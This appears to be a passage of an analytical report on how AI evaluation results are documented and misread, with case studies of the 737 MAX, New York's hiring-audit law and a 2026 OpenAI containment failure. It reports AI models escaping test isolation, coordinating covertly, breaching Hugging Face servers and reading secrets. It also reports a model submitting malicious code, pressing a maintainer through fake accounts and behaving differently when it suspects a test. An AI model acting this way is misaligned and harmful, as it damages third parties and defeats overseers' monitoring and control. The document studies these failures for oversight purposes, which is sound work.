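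Staufer and colleagues interviewed 10 experts from companies, non-profit organisations and government bodies, and concluded that auditors use evaluation reports more than policymakers do. The reports mostly assume a technical reader, but policymakers are short of time and technical knowledge and often read them only at a high level. The evidence about policymakers is second-hand, from one interviewee who researches evaluation policy and another who supports evaluations and the development of standards.

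One evaluator interviewed for *Audit Cards* said that reports contain little about the people who did the work because some authors lack the time and others believe the technical details are enough to show an evaluation's quality. An evaluator who believes this will see no reason to explain who paid for the test, but an official who cannot assess the method has little else to judge the result by. Interviewees said that people in the field mostly judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and past work, which an official new to the field does not know.

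The 20 reports fit this account. Twelve gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. Three covered the selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts, and even these mostly discussed the people whose performance was compared with the AI's. Twelve mentioned the assumptions behind the evaluation, such as how the test relates to real-world events, but none did so thoroughly. Evaluators had little guidance on these points. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for disclosures about the integrity of the process and two about the evaluators' access and resources.

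### What the figures on reporting measure

Reuel and colleagues also combined 101,955 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard tests run on many models). Their headline figures need to be interpreted as carefully as any test score.

| Figure | What the researchers counted | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring measure | Share that lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test |
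| 10.7% | 635 benchmarks | Share of 28 documentation fields that the median benchmark had filled in |
| 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark | Share with results from one party only |
| 51.9% | 181 groups of scores from several organisations | Share in which scores differed by more than 5% of the scale |

The 96.5% figure covers very few settings, and a result counts toward it if even one is blank. For an ordinary test there are only two, the temperature and the cap on length. For tests of agents, the researchers also looked for the software around the model, the plan of the test and its limits, and the last two were always missing. Someone who had all these settings might still fail to reproduce a score, because other things, such as hardware, can matter. A blank in the database also does not prove that the tester kept no record, since the setting could be in an appendix that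 nobody entered. On the 180 pairs for which both a developer and an outside party had published results, developers gave none of the basic settings, while outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average.

The median of 10.7% is three fields out of 28, but it probably reflects how the researchers filled the database as much as how well the benchmarks are documented. They took most of their descriptions from cards that another project generates automatically from papers and online repositories. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card, so one with a thorough paper but no card would look almost undocumented. MMLU-Pro, a widely used test with a card, had 26 fields filled in. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and the rest 11%.

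The 98.2% means only that no second party had published a result for the same model and benchmark. A reader could easily take it to mean that companies nearly always test their own models, but the one source is often independent, and outsiders supplied 87% of the results for GPT-5. The worry is that, with only one source, nobody can check a score against another party's result.

Scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of the 181 groups that could be checked (52%). On a test marked out of 100, that is more than five points. The paper also reports that in 7.2% of all model and benchmark pairs with several reporters, any score differed by that much. Quoting either percentage without saying what it covers could make the problem look about seven times larger or smaller.

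Some of the differences may not be real. The software that matched benchmark names across sources was right for 77.4% of the 200 names checked, and the researchers acknowledge that treating two benchmarks as one could inflate the disagreement. Their most striking example is Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, for which Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

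Sometimes there is no result to interpret. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared 186 reports that developers released with their models with 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scored each source from 0 to 3 for the detail it gave on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the later sources 2.64. Part of this gap arises because the study included developers' reports whether or not the company had tested for bias, but included outside studies only if they dealt with one of these subjects.

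An official who finds nothing about bias in a system card could conclude that the developer looked and found no problem. Interviews with 10 people at AI developers suggest other explanations. One said that bias depends so much on context that no suitable tests for it exist. Another said that their company plays the subject down in the current political climate. The omission of environmental impacts is more clearly a choice, since developers used to report them in some detail and then largely stopped. One interviewee explained that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". A better reporting form would do little about deliberate omissions, though it would help developers who forget to mention something.

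### What a complete record would leave open

Good documentation could show readers the settings, the version, the state of the safeguards and who paid for the test, but those readers could still disagree about what the result proved.

Kapoor and colleagues describe a test in which an AI agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but a person had to step in once because the agent forgot where it had stored some credentials. The researchers allow such help because they want to know the most that an agent can do. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can work unattended would have to count the same run as a failure.

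The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The total might reassure an official worried about agents flooding the App Store with apps, but the low development cost gives less reason for reassurance. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review process, which a safety researcher might find more important than the app.

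*Evaluation Cards* leaves out any judgement of whether a score is good enough, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction. It also warns that developers may present complete documentation as evidence of good testing, when it only shows that someone filled in the fields. This could lead an official who has learned to distrust incomplete reports to trust a complete one too much.

### Whether a high score means reliable behaviour

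*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the same five models averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related variants. They scored 100% on the most generous measure, which requires only one correct answer per family.

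If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each try and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885) and 50 times in a row about 22% of the time. An official who thinks of school marks may consider 97% excellent, while an engineer who wants to automate a job with 50 steps, all of which must go right, would expect the job to fail nearly four times out of five.

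The relevant figure depends on the reader's concern. Someone approving a medical assistant needs to know how often it fails, so the consistency figure matters. Someone worried about cyberattacks may care more about the generous measure, because an attacker who can try four times needs only one success. Developers could clear up much of the confusion by reporting the number of tries and both scores, but they could not settle how much consistency is enough.

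Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they chose ones where a failure would look absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. These scores are therefore not error rates for everyday work either, and a consistency score of 86% doesn't mean that a model will be consistent 86% of the time when it summarises contracts.

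### Whether behaviour in a test matches behaviour in use

Officials who read that a model behaved well in a test are likely to assume that it will behave the same way in use, which is risky if the model can recognise a test. The UK's AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

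Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, as cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Both figures may be right. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity and counted only tests in which awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice, and a model can consider that it is in a test without acting on the idea. An official who saw both numbers might think that one of the organisations had made a mistake, but a sentence of explanation next to each number would prevent this misunderstanding.

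A good result is harder to interpret when the model can recognise tests. One reader may conclude that the model is well behaved, and another that it behaves well when it suspects it is being watched. According to cheema, Anthropic accepts that test awareness affects its confidence in a model's safety, but offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore cannot tell how much to discount a good result.

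In July 2026, during AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then studied the model in simulated versions of the same test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation.

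The investigation gives two reasons to doubt that such a model is only playing a game, and that its behaviour in the game is a poor guide to how it would treat real people. First, the people in the original incident were real. Second, the model frequently attacked in simulations even when its answers to researchers' direct questions indicated that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An evaluator who follows this advice will record a failure where another, with the same transcript, might discard the run as an artefact of the test.

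Experts who have tested the models themselves also disagree about how to interpret good behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. Different mental models may not be the only cause of the dispute, since a developer has a commercial reason to credit training and each organisation may have data that the other lacks. But either explanation could produce the same score, and more detail about how the testers obtained it would not show which was right. They would need a different experiment, such as comparing a model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it does not.

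## How mismatched assumptions lead to missed problems

People who know they disagree about a test result can design another experiment to settle it. An unnoticed difference in assumptions does more damage, because people skip checks they think are unnecessary or already done by someone else.

### Four routes from a mismatch to a missed problem

The simplest way to miss a problem is to write a rule that covers the wrong thing. Suppose lawmakers think of an AI model as a product and require tests before any model goes on sale. A model that a company uses only for its own research would need no test, even if it could do more harm than anything the company sells. The company could comply fully, and officials could enforce the rule strictly, without anyone examining the more dangerous model.

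An approval can also rest on an outdated description of the system. An official might approve a chatbot that only answers questions, and its developers might later let it send emails and make payments. The developers may not report the change because they see it as a small new feature on the same model. The official would consider it a different system but still has only the old description.

People sometimes take a test result to show more than it does. A safety team might find that a model never tried to steal data during a month of tests on a computer that held nothing worth stealing. The lack of anything to steal may be the only reason for this result, but a manager who concludes that the model won't steal data will see no reason to pay for a harder test.

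Finally, each party may assume that another has checked for a risk. Evaluators might leave the security of the test computers to the infrastructure team, while the infrastructure team assumes that the evaluators will never run anything dangerous on them. Both teams could do their own work well and still never check whether the computers can contain a model that tries to escape.

Missing information, conflicting interests or a lack of skill can cause the same failures as mismatched assumptions, so anyone who blames a mismatch needs evidence of what people believed at the time. Some such evidence exists for an airliner, a city law on hiring software and an AI company's own tests.

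### What the aviation regulator knew about the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered commercial service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Columbian reported that the pilots on both flights struggled against software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), lowers the nose automatically under certain conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft with MCAS installed.

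During development, Boeing gave MCAS considerably more power to lower the nose but did not submit certification documents on the change to the FAA. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General established this in a timeline of the certification, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approve the level of pilot training told investigators that they had not known.

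The agency's flight testers therefore knew about the more powerful MCAS, while its certification engineers lacked a clear sense of how the software worked. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* reports that FAA officials concentrated on areas they considered high-risk, including the larger engines and changes to the landing gear. Boeing assumed that pilots unfamiliar with MCAS could cope if it malfunctioned, one of the faulty assumptions covered in JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

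The engineers gave their accounts after two fatal crashes, when they had good reason to say that nobody had told them, but the missing documents are evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory. The FAA also conceded that poor communication with Boeing and between its own offices had left it with an incomplete understanding. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020) quotes the Inspector General's finding of a "varied understanding of the final flight control design" among FAA offices.

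Much of the difference arose because the certification engineers had not heard a fact that their colleagues knew, rather than from the incongruence between frames that the phrase suggests. Telling them would have been enough to correct it. Assumptions may partly explain why the flight testers did not tell them. The testers may have supposed that Boeing had already reported the change, or not realised that the engineers' view of the aircraft's safety depended on it.

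MCAS was not properly reviewed again after Boeing expanded what it could do, so the FAA's approval rested on an outdated description. Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but its guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing aircraft model.

Delegation also made it easier for each side to assume that the other had checked. As certification went on, the FAA handed more and more tasks to Boeing, whose employees could approve designs as the FAA's deputies. An FAA engineer might assume that a deputy had examined the enlarged MCAS, and the deputy might assume that the FAA would object if it saw a problem. But the deputies were on Boeing's payroll, and the Inspector General had found evidence of "undue pressure" on them.

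Withheld information explains a large part of this failure. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed what Boeing had originally given it. According to The Columbian, the FAA concluded that the information was too unclear and incomplete for an independent reviewer to fully understand how MCAS worked or how its interactions with other systems could affect safety. Even an engineer with perfect judgement would therefore have missed something when working from those documents.

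Incentives explain much of the rest. Pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its production schedule. The House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes also cited a culture of concealment and Boeing's influence over how the FAA organised its oversight. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports the committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", even though those experts had understood the technical question well enough to object.

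The Senate Commerce Committee reported something similar. After the crashes, the FAA tested how quickly pilots in a simulator reacted to an MCAS failure, and Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the tests. Everyone involved knew by then what MCAS was and could do, so ignorance cannot explain the interference. Democrats led the House investigation and a Republican chaired the Senate committee, which makes it harder to dismiss either set of findings as partisan.

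Lack of staff is a weaker explanation, because the FAA's flight testers already knew about the change. With more engineers, the FAA could still have delegated less, and might then have examined MCAS itself.

### Who New York's hiring law covers

New York City's law on hiring software has a more basic problem than the FAA case, where the two groups were thinking about the same software. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an employer has any software that the law covers.

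New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias and the employer has published a summary of the results. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the law made New York the first place in the world to require and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. It took effect in July 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it.

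RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) quotes the law's definition of a tool, which starts broadly with "any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics". But the tool must also substantially assist or replace a person's decision. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

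Suppose two shops buy the same program to rank job applicants from 1 to 100. The first interviews only the top ten, so the law requires an audit. The second doesn't need one because it gives the ranking the same weight as references and a manager's reading of the application. If that manager is busy and in practice just follows the ranking, the law now requires an audit there too, even though the program hasn't changed. Only people inside the shop could notice, and they may sincerely believe that the manager still decides.

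*Null Compliance* reports that student investigators looked for signs of compliance at 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The law leaves employers to decide whether their tools fall under it, so an employer that published nothing might have had no covered tool, misread the definition or chosen to ignore the law. The paper's title refers to the problem that a lack of published audits cannot show whether employers are complying.

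Auditors had to decide for themselves what an audit involved. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) drew on their experience of auditing under the law and wrote that the lack of agreed procedures left auditors "to their own devices". They worried that audits would vary in quality and that auditors could be liable for false assurance. All six listed the audit firm BABL AI among their affiliations, so they had a commercial interest in the trained and accredited profession they recommended. Their account is still useful evidence of how auditors understood the job.

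Lam and colleagues distinguished two kinds of audit. In a direct assessment, the auditor tests the tool. In indirect verification, the company tests it and the auditor checks the company's evidence against set criteria. They designed their criteria for New York around indirect verification, arguing that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge their own work. They acknowledged that direct assessment may be better protection against rubber-stamping. A job applicant who reads that an independent auditor has examined a tool could easily assume that the auditor tested it, when the auditor may only have reviewed the company's evidence.

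The applicant could also take the result to show more than it does. The usual measure is an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The audits cover race and gender, but not disability or age, and they do not measure whether the tool picks good employees. The law does not set a pass mark. *Null Compliance* describes "bias audit" as too broad a name and prefers "disparate impact audit".

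The city mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years. This approach works only if applicants know that software has assessed them, recognise a missing audit and can reach the right office. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, reviewed how well it worked, and only 3 of the office's 12 test calls about the law reached the right place, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

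The state Comptroller's staff also reviewed 32 companies that the city had reviewed. The city had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance. These findings do not show that 17 companies had broken the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city's compliance reviews were inaccurate.

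Many employers may never have seriously asked whether the law covered their tools, and the city missed apparent problems even at companies it reviewed. The employers' failure may have started with a rule that covers the wrong thing, because whether a program needs an audit depends on how people habitually use it. The compliance study also cannot rule out that most of the 391 employers were right to think they had nothing to audit.

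Outsiders could not check the employers' decisions because companies withheld information about how much weight their managers gave a ranking. Incentives are at least as good an explanation for the low numbers. Publishing an audit with poor results risked bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, while publishing nothing carried little risk as long as the city rarely found problems. Even a company whose lawyers understood the law perfectly might have chosen to publish nothing.

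Both explanations fit the city's own reviews less well. The city had no obvious reason to protect the companies, and the state auditors found many more problems in the same group of 32. A lack of skill or effort is more plausible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's findings included inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete documentation and little proactive enforcement. The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, which suggests that it had no rival interpretation to defend.

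### The test that OpenAI thought was isolated

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents, without the safeguards used in the public versions, to measure the most they could do. This was reasonable only if the agents could not get out of the test environment. OpenAI intended most of them to have no access to the internet or to one another.

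That assumption was false. Agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

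In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR confirmed that roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were in contact, and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

OpenAI had several chances to discover this earlier. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* published with it.

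| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent in contact with others and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not know the significance of this |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents misusing a shared service during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
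| 5 July | A further alert revealed that the shared service was compromised | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, about four days before OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

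On 27 June the responders knew that the strange activity came from a hacking test. OpenAI has not explained why they let the test continue, but they may have expected signs of hacking from a model that was supposed to hack, and felt that finding the source of the alert resolved it. The same facts would have alarmed someone who thought first about containment, because agents that OpenAI meant to isolate were no longer isolated.

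On 5 July, staff treated the event as a security incident. They responded as a security team should to a compromised service, removing exposed credentials, blocking known weaknesses and telling the software's maker about the flaw. But the leaders in charge did not realise that the agents had been communicating or why that mattered. OpenAI later wrote that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". In Orlikowski and Gash's terms, this was a difference in the structure of frames. The security staff had a category for a broken service, but apparently none for a group of models working around their restrictions, which would have called the whole test into question.

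The company had also read too much into a test result. It had tested and validated the isolated environment before the incident, but the agents got out through flaws in a supporting service that nobody had known about. The validation could show only that the environment resisted the kinds of escape its designers had thought of, which left open whether a model tasked with finding unknown flaws would find one there.

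These tests also lacked a check that OpenAI already used elsewhere. It had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had concentrated them on staff's everyday use of coding agents and on many training runs. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. People who trusted the isolation may not have seen the need for monitors, and people who knew about the monitors may have assumed that they covered the most dangerous tests. OpenAI has not said which explanation is correct.

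The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover such a model. If so, rules written with released products in mind would have missed the prototype, although the failure occurred inside OpenAI and did not depend on European law.

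Almost everything known about the staff's beliefs comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent six days at the company's offices, with access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later, after the missed warnings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were outside the agreed scope. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of what the staff believed.

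METR took no payment, but it disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after an accident. It said these incentives affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

OpenAI has reason to prefer the explanation that its staff misunderstood the warnings, rather than that they understood them and carried on. California sued the company in November 2026, and the state's attorney general argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models hacked real systems during testing. Their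 disclosures make it more believable that OpenAI's staff shared a common mistake, but a common mistake can still be foreseeable.

The company's own wording varies too. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post it published the same day that they "should have" done so.

Withheld information explains little about the decision of 27 June, because the responders had already traced the activity to the test. It explains more about 5 July, because the internal team's observations from May had not reached the leaders in a form they understood. This could have happened without the team hiding anything. OpenAI was less open with outsiders. Nolan (2026) reported that the company had failed to disclose an earlier incident in which its agents took over a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed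 employees said they had known for weeks. If OpenAI had published that case promptly, evaluators elsewhere might have questioned whether their own tests were isolated.

Staff also had an incentive to keep the tests running, because stopping them delays research. When OpenAI later paused some of its training to improve security, it described the cost and delays as significant. There is no direct evidence that this incentive influenced the people on call in June. Responders were available and investigated both alerts, but they may have lacked the expertise to recognise what they found. OpenAI now wants specialists in alignment, safety, security and training to work on such incidents together.

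### Would a shared understanding have prompted the missing check?

We can judge whether a mismatch contributed to each failure by asking whether someone would have run the missing check if the people involved had agreed on what the facts meant, with the facts and their incentives unchanged. This is guesswork, and hindsight makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. But with this test, anyone who blames a mismatch has to specify who would have done what differently.

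Whether shared assumptions would have helped depends on whose knowledge is held constant. The FAA's certification engineers could not have reviewed a change they had never heard of, whatever their assumptions. But other parts of the agency had the information, and people who understand what their colleagues need are more likely to pass it on. It therefore makes sense to hold constant what each organisation knew, while assuming that a shared understanding could change who tells whom.

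If the 737 MAX's flight testers had realised that the engineers were relying on an old description of MCAS, one conversation could have prompted a new review. But a shared understanding would probably not have been enough to complete it. The reviewers would also have needed documents that Boeing had not supplied, and managers willing to back them against the company.

Events after the first crash support this verdict. In January 2019, nearly 20 months after the aircraft entered service, FAA engineers questioned Boeing in detail about MCAS at a series of meetings. Several said they had never seen a full picture of the system before. They wrote a report of their conclusions, but it was still under management review when the second aircraft crashed. The engineers now understood the system better and knew of a fatal accident, but this did not lead to action in time.

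Shared assumptions would mostly not have fixed the problems with Local Law 144. Even if employers, auditors and officials agreed on every word of the definition, an employer would still decide in private whether its managers gave the software's ranking the most weight, and would still have a reason to say they did not. A rule that covered every program that ranks applicants, however managers used the ranking, would help more than a better understanding of the current rule. The city's reviews of the 32 companies are a possible exception. If its reviewers had applied the same standard as the state auditors, they would probably have found more of the problems, but the difference could be due to training and care as much as to assumptions.

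Of the three cases, OpenAI's best supports the idea that mismatched frames cause failures, and they probably did cause this one. By 27 June the responders knew that agents in a supposedly isolated test were in contact with one another. If they had shared the view that any such contact meant the isolation had failed, what they already knew would have given them grounds to stop the test, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

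OpenAI's reaction on 5 July, only eight days later, is some evidence that incentives would not have prevented this. Under the same pressure to continue, staff took an important service offline once they saw that it was compromised. They had clearer signs of damage by then, so the comparison is imperfect. An outside investigation of what the responders and their managers thought in June could also overturn this conclusion, for instance if it found that someone had recognised the danger and decided to continue anyway.

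Even here, monitoring could have worked without a shared understanding. The monitors would have raised the alarm whatever the staff believed about hacking tests, though someone would still have had to act on it. OpenAI has since extended the monitors to these tests and is writing clearer rules on which teams must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule applies whether a responder thinks the activity is ordinary hacking or a failure of containment.

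## How much mismatch matters, and when differing views help

Investigators examined the 737 MAX, New York's hiring law and OpenAI's escaped agents because something had gone wrong. Such cases can show how mismatched assumptions cause harm, but not how often. Investigators rarely check whether people on successful projects misunderstood one another too. If they found mismatches just as large there, then finding one after a failure would explain very little about why the project failed.

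### Whether incongruence predicts failure

In their 2004 review *Making Sense of Technological Frames*, Davidson and Pai examined how researchers had used the idea of frames in the decade after Orlikowski and Gash proposed it. Of the 52 publications they found that cited the original paper, only five analysed anyone's frames. Further searches added three conference papers. The eight studies covered settings as different as the London insurance market, a financial institution replacing its email system and an online library for teaching earth science.

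All eight were case studies that relied on interviews, and six recorded people's frames at a single point in time. Those six can't show whether incongruence came before the trouble or resulted from it. Asking people what they used to think doesn't fully solve this, because they tend to reconstruct their earlier views in light of their current ones. For example, someone whose new computer system failed may sincerely remember having doubted it from the start.

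One of the eight was Davidson's own study, which followed a sales system project at an insurance company over time. During design and installation, neither developers nor users thought much about how the system would change daily work. This became important to users only once they had the system, and a difference that had always existed between the groups then became visible. Researchers surveying the groups at the design stage could easily have missed this difference or treated it as unimportant.

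Davidson and Pai concluded that the assumption that incongruence necessarily does harm "has not been critically examined". They cited some evidence from organisational research that differing frames can be harmless or even useful. But elsewhere in the review, they wrote that earlier studies had established the importance of incongruence and that it was time for new topics. The first conclusion is better supported, because eight case studies without comparison groups could show that troubled projects contain incongruence but not that incongruence caused the trouble.

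Shaw, Lee-Partridge and Ang (1997), in *Understanding End-User Computing Through Technological Frames*, came closest to a test, because they measured an outcome separately from the frames. They studied Otis Elevator's regional headquarters in Singapore, where 57 of about 85 computer users returned a survey on their satisfaction with the firm's computers and support. They then interviewed 14 computer staff, managers and other users, and judged whether the three groups had congruent frames on four subjects.

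| Subject | Frames of the three groups | Survey answers on that subject |
|---|---|---|
| What the technology is | Congruent | Satisfied |
| Why the firm adopted it | Congruent | Satisfied |
| How people use it | Partly congruent | Dissatisfied |
| Who is responsible for it | Incongruent | Dissatisfied |

Users were satisfied overall despite the incongruence across the four subjects. The researchers had expected such incongruence to go with general dissatisfaction, and they acknowledged that this assumption "was not borne out". They argued instead that incongruence and dissatisfaction are linked when each subject is considered separately.

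The table fits that argument, but four subjects are very little evidence. If two are satisfactory and two are not, a match this neat would occur by chance one time in six. The researchers also decided only after the survey which questions belonged to which subject. For responsibility, they used questions about data security and how quickly the computer staff fixed problems. Slow repairs annoy people whatever they believe about who is responsible for the computers. Davidson and Pai judged that the analysis did not support the claim that incongruence caused the dissatisfaction.

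Some of the differences at Otis could have persisted even if the groups had understood each other perfectly. Computer staff said that training courses saved time, while users and managers said that they took time. Both were right, because a two- or three-day course on Excel spared the computer staff a lot of questions but took two or three days of the users' time. Support outside office hours was a clearer case of incongruence, since users wanted it badly and the computer staff thought nobody needed it. According to Shaw and colleagues, discovering this difference led to plans to change the support.

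In *Technological Frames in the Digital Age*, Spieth, Röth and colleagues (2021) still found that research could not explain the consequences of differences in frames, and attributed this to the lack of a proper way to measure them. They developed a questionnaire with five dimensions: a person's own attitude to a technology, the value they see in its applications, and the influence of their organisation, their industry and their supervisor. The questionnaire measures one person's frame. Testing whether differences between groups' frames predict failure would mean giving it to several groups at the start of many projects, comparing their answers and tracking how the projects turned out.

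Case studies published since 2004 have found both harms and benefits when people hold differing views of a technology. *A Cognitive Method for Comparing and Elaborating on Technology Frames* (Ghobadi and Mathiassen, 2023) cites some in which these differences led to misunderstanding, conflict and contradictory actions, and others in which they were useful, for instance because they encouraged people to explore new ideas or helped departments work together. Some of these benefits depended on managers keeping out of political contests. The size of a difference is therefore probably not enough to predict whether it will do harm.

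### How to measure a difference in frames

In one of the eight early studies, Sahay and colleagues interviewed technical experts and users of mapping software, listed the problems that came up and had both groups rate each one. They analysed the ratings with multidimensional scaling, which converts ratings into distances and places similar answers close together on a map. This let them measure the gap between the groups on each problem, but they did not check whether larger gaps went with worse results.

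To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose engineers, evaluators and regulators rate four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their average ratings are as follows.

| Statement | Engineers | Evaluators | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A model's safeguards are part of the model | 1 | 2 | 5 |
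| A little further training makes it a new model | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Developers can explain why a model gave a particular answer | 2 | 1 | 4 |

A simple measure of the distance between two groups is their average gap across the four statements. Between engineers and evaluators it is (0 + 1 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1. Between evaluators and regulators it is (2 + 3 + 0 + 3) ÷ 4 = 2, and between engineers and regulators it is (2 + 4 + 2 + 2) ÷ 4 = 2.5. On a map, engineers and evaluators would be fairly close together, and regulators would be farther from both.

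This map would mislead anyone worried about model updates. Engineers and evaluators are the closest pair overall, but they disagree about further training, while evaluators and regulators agree about it exactly. An engineer might therefore not mention a small update that an evaluator would have wanted to test. The average distance does not show this disagreement because it counts every statement equally.

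Group averages can also hide disagreement within a group. If half the regulators answered 1 and the other half 5, their average would be 3, although none of them held a moderate view and they had no shared frame on that point.

Ready-made statements also cover only what the researchers thought to ask about. A repertory grid avoids this by letting people supply their own categories. The researcher picks several systems, such as a chatbot, a coding agent, a spam filter and a licence plate reader, and asks how two of them are alike and differ from a third. Someone might answer that two of them wait for instructions and the third acts by itself. That contrast becomes a scale, and the person rates every system on it. After several rounds, the researcher has a list of the distinctions this person uses when thinking about AI.

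If engineers and regulators produced quite different lists, their frames would differ in structure as well as in content. A grid of past security incidents might have shown before July 2026 that some of OpenAI's responders had no category for models working together to get around their restrictions. Davidson and Pai report Tan and Hunter's suggestion that the exercise can also help participants notice their own unstated assumptions. This would be useful to an organisation but awkward for a researcher, because measuring the frames could change them.

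Ghobadi and Mathiassen prefer causal maps, in which people write down concepts and draw arrows from causes to effects. An engineer might draw an arrow straight from "passes the tests" to "safe to release", while an evaluator might put "the tests resemble real use" between the two. The engineer and evaluator use the same words but reason differently, and a rating scale might not detect this difference.

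All of these methods take time, and most of the categories they produce apply only to the organisation studied, so results from an insurance company are hard to compare with results from a library. This is one reason research on frames has not produced a figure for how much incongruence matters.

### What research on teams has found

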